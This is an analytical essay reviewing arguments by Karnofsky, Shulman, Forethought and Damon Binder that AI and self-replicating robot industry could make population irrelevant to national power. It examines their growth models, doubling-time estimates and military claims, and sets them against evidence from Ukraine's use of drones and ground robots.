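# Would robot economies make population irrelevant to national power? The arguments of Karnofsky, Shulman and Forethought

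## Why population has counted, and Karnofsky's argument about copied workers

Population is one of the oldest measures of national strength. Other things being equal, a country with more people has more workers, a larger tax base and more potential soldiers. Several writers on artificial intelligence have made arguments that seem to imply this connection could end. Their premise is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. If machines could do all work, including building more machines, a country could add workers by making them, and its economic and military strength would no longer depend on how many people it has.

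Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the economic core of the idea in two 2021 essays about copied minds. Carl Shulman later applied similar reasoning to robot industry. The Forethought institute and Damon Binder estimated how fast such an industry could grow, and Tom Davidson and others asked which countries would gain. These arguments assume that AI can do all human work. If AI does only most of that work, the results could be quite different.

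### What people contribute to a state

People strengthen a state by producing output, part of which the government can tax and spend. At any given level of productivity, more people produce more output, but headcount alone has never been enough. A billion people who each produce $5,000 a year have the same total output as a hundred million who each produce $50,000, but they need far more of it for food and shelter, which leaves less for an army. People also contribute more directly as soldiers, since an army that fights with human beings has to recruit them from the population.

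Once someone has had an idea, any number of people can use it, so a larger population that produces more ideas can raise output per person as well as total output. But ideas also cross borders, so a state keeps less of the benefit of its inventors than of its soldiers.

Political scientists have built headcount into their measures of national strength. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2022, has six indicators for each state: total population, urban population, military personnel, military expenditure, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. Researchers calculate the Composite Index of National Capability by averaging a state's shares of the world total on the six indicators, so half of the index is based on counts of people. A state with 10% of the world's people, city dwellers and soldiers but 1% of its military spending,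 energy consumption and iron and steel production scores 5.5%, and a state with those percentages swapped scores the same. The codebook, *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), defines power as the ability to exercise and resist influence, and warns that material capabilities are not identical to power.

### Why labour limits growth

Economists often summarise an economy with a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs that go into it. A common version is

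Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, energy supply), L is labour and A is productivity, the amount of output that a given quantity of capital and labour yields. The form dates from 1928. Border (2004), in *On the Cobb–Douglas Production Function*, recounts how the economist Paul Douglas noticed that labour's share of American output had stayed near 74% from 1909 to 1918, although the ratio of capital to labour had changed, and asked the mathematician Charles Cobb for a function that would fit. Their original exponents were one quarter for capital and three quarters for labour.

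Suppose a country doubles its capital and keeps the same workers. Output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. After a second doubling, the country has four times the machines but only 1.6 times the output, and maintaining and replacing the machines costs four times as much. Eventually that cost uses up everything the country is willing to invest, and growth from investment alone stops. If the country doubles capital and labour together, output doubles, and the next doubling is no harder than the last. A country can use its output to build more machines, but to get more workers it must either wait about twenty years for children to grow up or attract people from abroad.

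If labour could be manufactured too, that limit would disappear. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls such labour "accumulable", meaning that people can increase its stock by reinvesting output. A country could then grow at a steady exponential rate without any improvement in technology, by investing part of its output in machines and part in workers. If the new workers also do research, A rises as well, and the growth rate increases over time. Standard models of research-driven growth predict this superexponential pattern once AI can substitute for human labour well enough.

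The formula may be less reliable in such a world, because its exponents come from economies in which people did the work. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) calls it the workhorse of long-term forecasting and lists the fixed exponents among its restrictive assumptions. The general point, that an input nobody can produce on demand holds back the growth of everything else, depends much less on the exact numbers.

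### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Karnofsky asks what would happen if that input could be produced on demand. The title refers to a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes an identical copy of anyone who walks in. Karnofsky assumes that the copies are adults with the original's skills and memories, that there is no limit to their number, and that each one costs something to make.

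Some of the gain would come from copying people with scarce skills. Copies of a leading biologist could run the experiments the original has no time for, or take up chemistry and physics. The larger effect would come from a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In Karnofsky's example, two people live on two units of corn and have one idea each. Each idea doubles the harvest, which grows to eight units and supports eight people. Their eight ideas are less potent, each multiplying the harvest by only 1.5, but together they raise it from 8 units to about 205.

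Karnofsky thinks this loop drove most of economic history but broke a few hundred years ago with the demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children. After that, extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. On this view, population is the bottleneck to explosive growth, and copying workers would remove that bottleneck. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century. Karnofsky suggests that with a Duplicator it could double every year or every month. Monthly doublings would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year, so limited supplies of energy and materials would soon stop them.

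A footnote gives a numerical example. A hundred people produce one unit of resources each, it takes ten units to make one more copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. If all output goes into copies, the first four years run as follows.

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | New copies | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1.000 | 100.0 | 10.0 | – |
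| 2 | 110.0 | 1.050 | 115.5 | 11.6 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.103 | 134.0 | 13.4 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 135.0 | 1.158 | 156.2 | 15.6 | 16.6% |

Growth speeds up because making a copy always takes ten units, while each person produces more every year. At the start, one worker needs ten years to produce enough for a copy, but by year 15 this has fallen to about five. The slight acceleration in the table compounds, and Karnofsky reports that the numbers eventually grew too large for the spreadsheet program. A version with population growing at a constant exponential rate ran for about a thousand years without that problem.

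With these figures, output first doubles within a single year after about 46 years, so the example does not start with doublings of a year or a month. If a copy cost one unit instead of ten, output would more than double in the first year. How fast output grows depends almost entirely on the price of a worker relative to what the worker produces, and Karnofsky chose ten units only to represent copies being costly. For robots, the later estimates by Forethought and Binder try to measure that price. The example also leaves out what workers consume, and it has no capital, so twice as many people produce twice as much. In the production function above, twice the labour with the same machines yields only 59% more.

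The faster figure is based instead on history. Karnofsky cites David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which fits an accelerating curve to several thousand years of economic data. If extended, the curve reaches infinity sometime in the next century. Karnofsky takes this as a sign of very fast growth up to some physical limit, and acknowledges that researchers dispute whether past growth followed such a curve. In a note in *The Most Important Century*, the Cold Takes blog series that includes both essays, he judges that his conclusions would hold even if it had not, though with somewhat weaker support. That seems fair for the mechanism, which growth theory supports separately, but less so for the speed.

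Karnofsky grants that ideas may also get harder to find. In that case, he says, a growing population speeds up technology only if it grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Human populations have struggled to do this since birth rates fell, but a population of copies might do so easily, at least for a while.

### From copied people to AI

Nobody expects a real Duplicator, and Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) replaces it with software. Digital people are simulated human minds that run on computers, live in virtual environments and can be copied like any other program. Karnofsky concedes that nobody can make them today, but they would have advantages over the Duplicator's copies. They could run faster, perhaps thousands of times faster, or more slowly to save money. A digital person could also make hundreds of temporary copies to try different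 approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful copy.

Digital people have no bodies, and Karnofsky accepts that they might be poor substitutes in jobs that need physical skill or personal contact. He thinks this matters little, because explosive growth only requires them to expand the supply of computers, and with it their own numbers. Robots could in principle mine the raw materials, following designs and instructions from digital people. Research on better chips could happen entirely in software. Robots could in principle also do the manufacturing, and better-designed solar panels, also made by robots, could supply the energy.

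The reply usefully narrows the problem, because a closed loop of mines, chip factories and solar plants is much smaller than a whole economy. But it deals with the copied workers' lack of bodies by assuming good enough robots, and it qualifies its claim about physical work with "in principle". Karnofsky does not say how many robots would be needed, what they would cost, or who would build the first ones. Shulman's argument about robot industry starts from these unanswered questions.

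Karnofsky's essays lay the groundwork for a claim about AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he introduces PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". By this he means one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and work on making further systems cheaper. This would restart the loop in which ideas raise output and output supports more minds, without anyone having to simulate a human brain. He argues that computers in 2021 had not restarted the loop because humans still had to do part of the work of innovation, and the number of humans grows slowly.

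PASTA is narrower than AGI. Karnofsky thinks automated science would be enough to transform the century, even if AI could not cook, nurse or stand guard. The difference matters for national power because an army and an industrial base need a great deal of labour that is not research.

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (October 2021), Karnofsky identified what he considered the weakest point of the series. AI might automate 99% of what scientific progress requires, but progress could still be held up by the last 1%, such as an experiment that takes a year to run or a regulator's approval. If a project takes 100 days and people must do one day of it, machines that do the rest instantly can make it at most 100 times faster. If people must do ten days of it, the limit is ten times. Karnofsky agrees that his conclusions need extreme automation but argues that this automation need only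 cover a small set of activities, such as making computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots. He also says that he has conveyed the intuition without thoroughly demonstrating it.

### What Karnofsky says about states

Neither *The Duplicator* nor the essay on digital people discusses which states would be powerful. The closest passage is a warning about a race in which individuals copy themselves in the hope of taking over the population. Elsewhere in the series, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky worries that countries or coalitions might race to multiply their digital people or AIs, or go to war. He also notes that the government of the country where PASTA first appears could make many of the crucial decisions. The *Digital People FAQ* predicts that digital people would become "the dominant political and military players in the world" because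 of their numbers and speed, but this compares them with biological people and doesn't address how countries would rank.

Karnofsky goes further in a later post outside the series, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He writes that the countries leading on AI could become far more powerful than the rest, and compares them with the "few smallish European states" that once took over much of the world. He attributes this power to a technological lead and does not mention population size. If AI packs centuries of progress into months, a head start of a few months is worth centuries.

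The claim that copied workers would make a country's population irrelevant to its power is therefore the reader's inference. It is a natural inference, but it changes the argument. Karnofsky thinks copying minds would be so powerful because the number of minds matters enormously. Only the number of human beings among them would lose its importance. A small country could then have as many workers as a large one if it could obtain as many computers and robots and as much energy to run them, but populous countries often begin with more land, power plants and factories.

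## Shulman's argument from AI minds to robot industry and military power

Carl Shulman argues that human workers, taking instructions from AI, would build the first robots. Shulman is an independent researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (June 2023). Patel asked him what would happen once AI could do AI research as well as the best people in the field. His account begins with software, moves on to converted car factories and ends with a robot workforce larger than the human one. In a 2024 interview, he extended the argument to weapons and nuclear deterrence.

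### Software first, then human hands

Shulman expects AI to have its first large effects where it needs the least new equipment. Better software can run immediately on every chip already installed, while a better chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve existing chips. AI would therefore speed up AI software research first, leading to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable by doing the research that improves it. As the gains from software ran out, AI would also be running the machines that computers can already control, such as cars, industrial robots and remotely operated equipment.

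Patel suggested that existing robots might lack the dexterity for much physical labour. Shulman added that there were also few of them, since the world made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. Hands are probably the scarcest part. Manufacturers make very few robot hands, partly because nobody has software good enough to control them. Excellent control software would give them a reason to mass-produce hands, but the factories would still take time to build.

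Until there are enough robots, Shulman expects AI to direct the physical work of some of the world's billions of people. A worker with no training in the job wears a smartphone on a headset, and the AI watches through the camera and talks the worker through each movement. He guesses that hand movements make up about 10% of the work people do now, because even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If AI did the other 90%, a rich country could move office staff into physical jobs and have about ten times as much manual labour. He also thinks AI coaching could raise the productivity of low-paid workers around the world five- or tenfold, towards the level of rich countries.

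The tenfold figure depends on that guess of 10%. If hand movements were 30% of work, a country could gain at most a little over threefold by this route. Some skill is also physical. A headset can show a novice where to weld, but the novice will still weld badly for a while. Even so, population would matter more during this phase than it does today, because a country with many underused workers could supply a lot of manual labor, provided it could get the AI and the factories.

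### Converting the car industry

Those hands would build robots, and Shulman thinks car factories could be converted for the work. By his 2023 figures, the car industry made over 60 million cars a year and had revenue of over $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions of dollars for industrial robots. His precedent is the Second World War, when the United States converted civilian industry to military production over several years without AI.

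Shulman says the converted industry could make about a billion human-size robots a year if it produced the same mass of machines as before. That is consistent with the weight of the cars it makes now. At roughly 1.5 tonnes each, 60 million cars weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots. The cost is harder to reconcile, because the car industry's revenue of two trillion dollars comes to only $2,000 per robot, while Shulman puts some of the better industrial robots at $50,000. He acknowledges that high-end robots are worth more per kilogram than cars, but argues that AI would remove most of the wage bill, because wages mostly pay for knowledge and judgement. That might close part of the 25-fold gap in cost. Elsewhere in the interview he suggests that a robot might eventually cost $5,000, but a billion robots at that price would still cost two and a half times the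 car industry's revenue.

Shulman then supposes that the robot industry grows to ten times the size of today's car industry, or about a third of the present world economy, and makes 10 billion humanoid robots a year. At that point, he says, the few billion human workers are "no longer very important for the physical tasks". His assumptions imply that this would happen sooner. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as about four people on 40-hour weeks, so a billion robots as capable as people would match four billion full-time workers. From then on, the industrial base (the factories, machines, energy supply and infrastructure a country can use for civilian or military production) could expand without more people.

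### How quickly robots could pay for more robots

To estimate the speed of that expansion, Shulman starts with payback time, which is how long a machine takes to produce as much value as it cost. A factory worker might earn $50,000 for a 2,000-hour year, or $25 an hour. At that rate, a robot doing the same work for all 8,760 hours of the year would produce about $219,000. Shulman's figure is "a few hundred thousand dollars", since the best workers are worth more. A $50,000 robot would then pay for itself in two or three months.

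Shulman then corrects this estimate. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. To double in one year, the whole industrial system must build a second set of factories within that year and spread their full cost over only one year's robots. Shulman thinks this could raise capital costs tenfold. He also expects mass production, better designs and the removal of human wages to cut costs by a factor of ten or more, so the two effects roughly cancel.

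The result is sensitive to the size of those savings. The table below uses the $219,000 figure and pessimistically assumes that the robot's whole price is factory cost, so all of it rises tenfold.

| Cost savings | Robot's cost before correction | Cost after tenfold correction | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $500,000 | 27 months |
| Twofold | $25,000 | $250,000 | 14 months |
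| Fivefold | $10,000 | $100,000 | 5.5 months |
| Tenfold | $5,000 | $50,000 | 2.7 months |

A real correction could be much smaller. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If TSMC charged a single year's customers for the full value of that plant and equipment, its prices would be about two and a half times as high. But TSMC's suppliers would also have to double their own factories, and would charge more as a result.

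Shulman acknowledges that financial payback is also only a rough guide to physical growth. The robot earns so much because human labour is scarce and expensive, and the price of robot work will fall once robots are plentiful. Physical growth ultimately depends on how much robot time, material and energy it takes to make another robot and everything that supports it. Shulman notes that the leading solar panels already generate the energy used to make them in under a year, and in about two-thirds of a year in the best locations. He accepts that rapid expansion would lengthen this, because building the factories also takes energy. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, and he thinks another tenfold improvement could bring the doubling time for energy down to around a month.

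Shulman concludes that in less than a year robots could produce more than human physical labour does, and the robot population could then double every few months. This conclusion relies on his own judgement of the cost savings. Forethought and Binder later tried to estimate the doubling time in more detail, and many economists doubt that growth could be so fast.

Shulman uses fast-breeding organisms to show that physics allows complex systems to copy themselves quickly. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes when food is abundant, cyanobacteria can double in a day or less on sunlight, and fruit flies, which have bodies and small brains, can produce hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. These examples are weak evidence of how quickly machines made of steel and silicon could multiply, because such machines need mines, smelters and chip factories. Shulman prefers not to rely on them.

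### From industry to military power

Shulman explicitly makes the link between human population and national power that Karnofsky left readers to infer. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that after AI the basis of economic, industrial and military power is "no longer so much about the human populations and skills and productivity". Such power would depend instead on access to natural resources. His claim assumes AI and robots that can do the work. He thought this transition was more likely than not to begin within twenty years.

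The military argument is that an economy with many times the energy and materials can make many times the equipment, and AI can guide each weapon individually. Weapons that need no human operator can also be far smaller. Nobody could assign a person to each of 100 billion drones the size of insects or mice. Drones that make their own decisions also keep working where an enemy blocks radio signals. Shulman imagines trillions of small drones, hundreds to thousands for every person on Earth, which would make them a weapon of mass destruction.

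The same abundance could undermine nuclear deterrence, which works because an attacker expects a devastating reply. A country with enough industry might field thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and send tiny drones behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons before launch. Shulman says a conflict with a rival one or two years behind "might be no contest", because the leader could disable the other side's forces without taking or inflicting significant casualties. He had similarly said in 2023, in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that a major power left out of the expansion "would be helpless" against one that had gone through it.

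The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast industry doubles. If two countries follow the same path one year apart and industry doubles every month, the leader has 4,096 times as much industry. If it doubles every three months, the leader has 16 times as much, or 256 times with a two-year lead. If it doubles once a year, the ratios are only two and four, and smaller countries have often fought on against worse odds. A lead of a year or two therefore means "no contest" only if doubling times are at the fast end of Shulman's estimates and the leader turns its new industry into working weapons before the rival catches up or attacks.

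Even a huge material advantage might not protect a country from a nuclear arsenal, because its defence would have to be almost perfect. If a rival launched 1,000 warheads and each had a 99.9% chance of being stopped, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all would be only 37%. Thousands of interceptors per missile would greatly improve the odds of stopping each warhead, but only if the interceptors failed independently. A decoy that fooled one could fool all of them, since they would probably share sensors and software. The rival would also have its arsenal from the first day, when the leader had few interceptors.

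### The Gulf War comparison

Shulman cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can be decisive. He puts the casualty ratio at hundreds or a thousand to one in favour of the American-led coalition, and attributes much of this to guided munitions. The ratio is uncertain because estimates of Iraqi military deaths run from a few thousand to about 100,000. The coalition lost a few hundred, so the ratio could be anywhere from about ten to one to several hundred to one. Most of the bombs the coalition dropped were unguided, and it also had control of the air, better-trained troops and more than half a million soldiers.

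The example supports the general point that a more advanced force can win with very small losses. It supports the claim about deterrence much less, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Shulman also describes the technological gap in that war as a few decades, so the example applies to a rival one or two years behind only if AI produces decades of military progress in that time.

### What machines have replaced in Ukraine

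Russia's war in Ukraine gives more recent evidence on whether machines can replace soldiers. Ukraine has fewer people than Russia, and analysts estimate that it is short of 300,000 troops, according to Livingstone (2026) in *'We don't have infantry'*. Livingstone reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, with drones, ground robots, mines and artillery filling the gaps. Drones have also become the main cause of casualties. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites an estimate by the French Institute of International Relations that their share rose from under 10% in 2022 to about 80% in 2025. But this rise doesn't show that armies need fewer soldiers, because an army can change its main weapon and still need as many people.

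The best evidence that robots are replacing soldiers comes from supply and evacuation. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) cites military data showing that Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. One brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). About 95% of that brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and only 2% are combat.

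Much of this moves people out of danger without removing them from the army. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator, and the head of one robotics company estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), operating ground robots remotely also does not drastically cut the number of personnel, but the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot. That is still a large gain for a country short of recruits. Using a 2024 model, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%.

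The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a Ukrainian army corps that wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year. It adds that robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), based on research with Ukrainian units, concludes that infantry still hold ground. It also finds that Ukraine had used drones to make up for a shortage of recruits, and that the thinly manned defences left gaps that small groups of Russian soldiers could slip through.

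Autonomy is improving, at least for driving. In November 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, although soldiers had scanned the route beforehand and its crew still watched for mines and drones (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). In December a manufacturer announced that AI had driven its robots along a 17-hour front-line route, which it called a world first (Katola 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). Such systems could eventually let one operator supervise several machines, but they are still a long way from the weapons in Shulman's argument, which would find and attack targets without an operator.

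An army that replaces soldiers with robots needs factories to replace the robots it loses. In Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, a commander says that ground robots near the city of Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. If that were true along the whole front, August's 25,143 missions would have used up between 6,000 and 8,500 robots, compared with about 2,000 at the older rate. This fits Shulman's view that military strength would come to depend more on industrial output.

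The war has also gone badly for Russia, the side with more people. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), Russian forces gained an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 a year earlier, and their casualties have reportedly exceeded recruitment since December 2025. The institute attributes the change to several causes, including better Ukrainian planning and Russia's loss of access to Starlink satellite internet, so drones alone do not explain it.

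Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a technological lead long enough to test the "no contest" claim. RUSI found that Russia reduced Ukraine's advantage in drones by copying Ukrainian tactics. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated 28 armed ground robots that Ukraine sent at Russian lines without any soldiers in the autumn of 2026.

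## How fast a robot economy could double: the estimates of Forethought and Damon Binder

Shulman's estimate that a robot industry could double every few months relied on his judgement of future cost savings. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to estimate the doubling time more directly in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The title refers to rapid growth in physical production as automated factories and robots build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

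In 2026 Damon Binder made a more detailed calculation from US industrial statistics. His estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's both put the doubling time at about a year once AI can do all the work. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder helped suggest one of their methods.

### Three stages

Like Shulman, Forethought expects physical production to take off later than AI research. It also expects slower growth, because a company that designs a perfect robot will need years to make a million of them.

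In the first stage, AI directs human physical labour. In the second, robots replace the human workers, making factories fully autonomous. A large collection of machines could reproduce itself by making the parts for more machines, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, which uses very small machines to build things because they can copy themselves faster than large ones.

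Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI coaching would bring average workers up to the level of the best (2×), better planning would do the same for average firms (3×), and office workers would move into manual jobs (2×). The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The worker and firm gains may overlap, since the best firms are partly better because they have better workers. If the gains overlapped completely, the total would be six. The best firms also tend to have better machines, which advice cannot supply. Shulman also estimated a tenfold increase, but he attributed all of it to moving office staff into physical work, which Forethought counts as only a doubling.

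### Two estimates of the first doubling

Forethought gives more weight to a method that compares the value of today's factories with what they produce. In 2022 US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate it would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce as much capital as it already had. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since private US industry as a whole has about $27 trillion of capital. The ratio is the same either way.)

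Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimated doubling time a little. The calculation also ignores labour costs, but Forethought thinks that running factories day and night would more than make up for them. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, leaving roughly six months to a year.

This method leaves out much of the supply chain. A new factory needs ore, electricity and construction work, so mines and power stations would have to double as well. Power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so including them would lengthen the estimated doubling time.

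The other method is a payback calculation like Shulman's, with a more expensive robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock (3×) and matches the most productive workers (2×) would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Like Shulman, Forethought corrects for the cost of new factories, which rises tenfold if the robot population doubles in one year and fivefold if it doubles in two. In two years a robot would do $480,000 of work. Even if its whole price were factory cost, a fivefold increase would raise it only to $500,000, so a robot would roughly pay for itself at a doubling time of about two years. Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years, then halves this, assuming that AI would remove the cost of human planning and design.

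Forethought's estimates of the doubling time are inconsistent. The main text puts the first doubling time at around a year, "rather than a month or a decade". The appendix gives reasons to expect the shorter end of its range, but then concludes that the doubling time is likely to be "a few years". Over ten years, a stock that doubles annually grows about 1,000-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows about tenfold.

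### How learning could shorten later doublings

The cost of making a product usually falls as manufacturers make more of it. If the cost of making robots halves, the same output buys twice as many, and their growth rate doubles. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about three for the whole economy, between two and ten for energy industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips. Forethought thinks one to five is likely for robots.

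With a figure of three and a first doubling time of one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The stock is then 512 times as large after 5.25 years. Without any learning it would have grown about 38-fold. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| First doubling time | Doublings needed to halve cost | Years to 8× | Years to 64× | Years to 512× |
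|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 1 year | 5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 1 year | No learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 years | 3 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 15.75 |

This is superexponential growth, and some physical limit would have to stop it, because taken literally it becomes infinite. In the 5.25-year case, all later doublings, however many there were, would fit into the following nine months.

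The learning rates are also uncertain. The figure for the whole economy is based on research effort rather than units produced, so applying it to robots assumes that cumulative robot research doubles whenever the robot population does. Some learning also takes calendar time. Engineers have to run parts for two years to see which ones wear out by then, and they could not wait that long if the industry doubled every month. Forethought acknowledges that if some other kind of equipment became cheaper more slowly than robots did, it could slow overall growth.

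Forethought bases its estimate of the maximum speed on animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. These comparisons are as weak as Shulman's, and they don't set a limit, because evolution did not select for copying factories quickly and engineers might do better.

Forethought also checks whether robots could reach such speeds before the Earth ran out of room. At 100 watts per robot, 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. On the three-doublings curve, growth on that scale would cut the doubling time to a few hours.

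However, most of that billionfold growth would only bring robots up to the scale of the industry that already exists. The same 5% of sunlight is about 500 times the world's current energy use, so the industrial base as a whole could double only about nine times unless it became more energy-efficient. On the same curve, nine doublings would cut the doubling time from a year to about six and a half weeks, which is close to the rat's rate but far slower than the fly's.

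### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) focuses on the supply chain that Forethought's first method leaves out. Binder works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and his calculations grew out of a project that Karnofsky started. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, but assumes no other new technology. He argues that this AI could also do physical work by operating machines remotely, as people have since the 1940s.

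Binder's data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses. Together, the tables show roughly how much steel, electricity, machinery and construction it would take to expand any part of the economy.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. Suppose a single industry has $100 of capital and makes $80 of goods a year. It uses up $30 of those goods as materials and needs another $10 to replace worn-out machines. It can add the remaining $40 to its capital, so it grows at 40% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. With hundreds of industries the condition is

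x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the materials used per unit of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, B the capital required, and g is the growth rate. The solution is the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest possible g. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by g.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American methods could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy lacks workers for new factories. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital.

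Binder gives the details in a technical series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), using 398 of the industries. If plants kept their present operating hours, the economy would double in about 15 months. If they ran as intensively as they could in an emergency, it would double in ten or eleven months. With construction delays and more expensive mining included, doubling would take 1.2 years at emergency intensity, or nine months if every plant ran all 168 hours of the week.

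The price of robots matters less in Binder's estimate than in Forethought's payback calculation, because robots are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. That seems a little too strong, because in his technical version a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time at present operating hours from about 15 months to just over two years.

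Delays reduce growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster. If new capital takes τ years to start working, an economy that would otherwise grow at rate r grows at rate g, where g = r · e^(−gτ). With a six-month delay, an economy that would have doubled in 10.5 months takes about 14. If its capital were twice as productive, it would double in a little over five months without the delay and almost nine with it.

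An economy also has to provide for its people. Binder estimates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output, but he expects competition to keep reinvestment above half. In his example, two countries start at the same size, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much.

The main uncertainty may be how the process starts. The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines for rapid growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder models the shift and finds that output of machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power generation is already a large industry and is expensive to expand. Even full automation would therefore not immediately produce an economy that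 doubles in a year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* argues that later growth could be faster than the 2017 tables imply. Companies chose today's production methods because workers were expensive, and they built offices because people needed a place to work. With cheap robot labour, they could go back to methods that used more workers and less machinery. By Binder's measure, the American economy's maximum growth rate was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. He estimates that choosing methods suited to robots would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

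Growth could also be slower. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years. A single product could also be very hard to scale up, which industry averages would not show. Readers of the series suggested advanced chips, and Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital required, though he had not investigated them in detail. The calculation of the maximum rate also ignores trade and assumes an economy that makes everything it needs, which no country now does.

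### What robot makers produce now

Actual robot production provides a check on the estimates for the early years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated robot output in 2025 and how fast it had been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
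| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. The number of humanoid robots has grown much faster, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière think this trend is unreliable because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

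They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else used any. Building a new factory also takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, although American companies could convert car plants in six to ten months.

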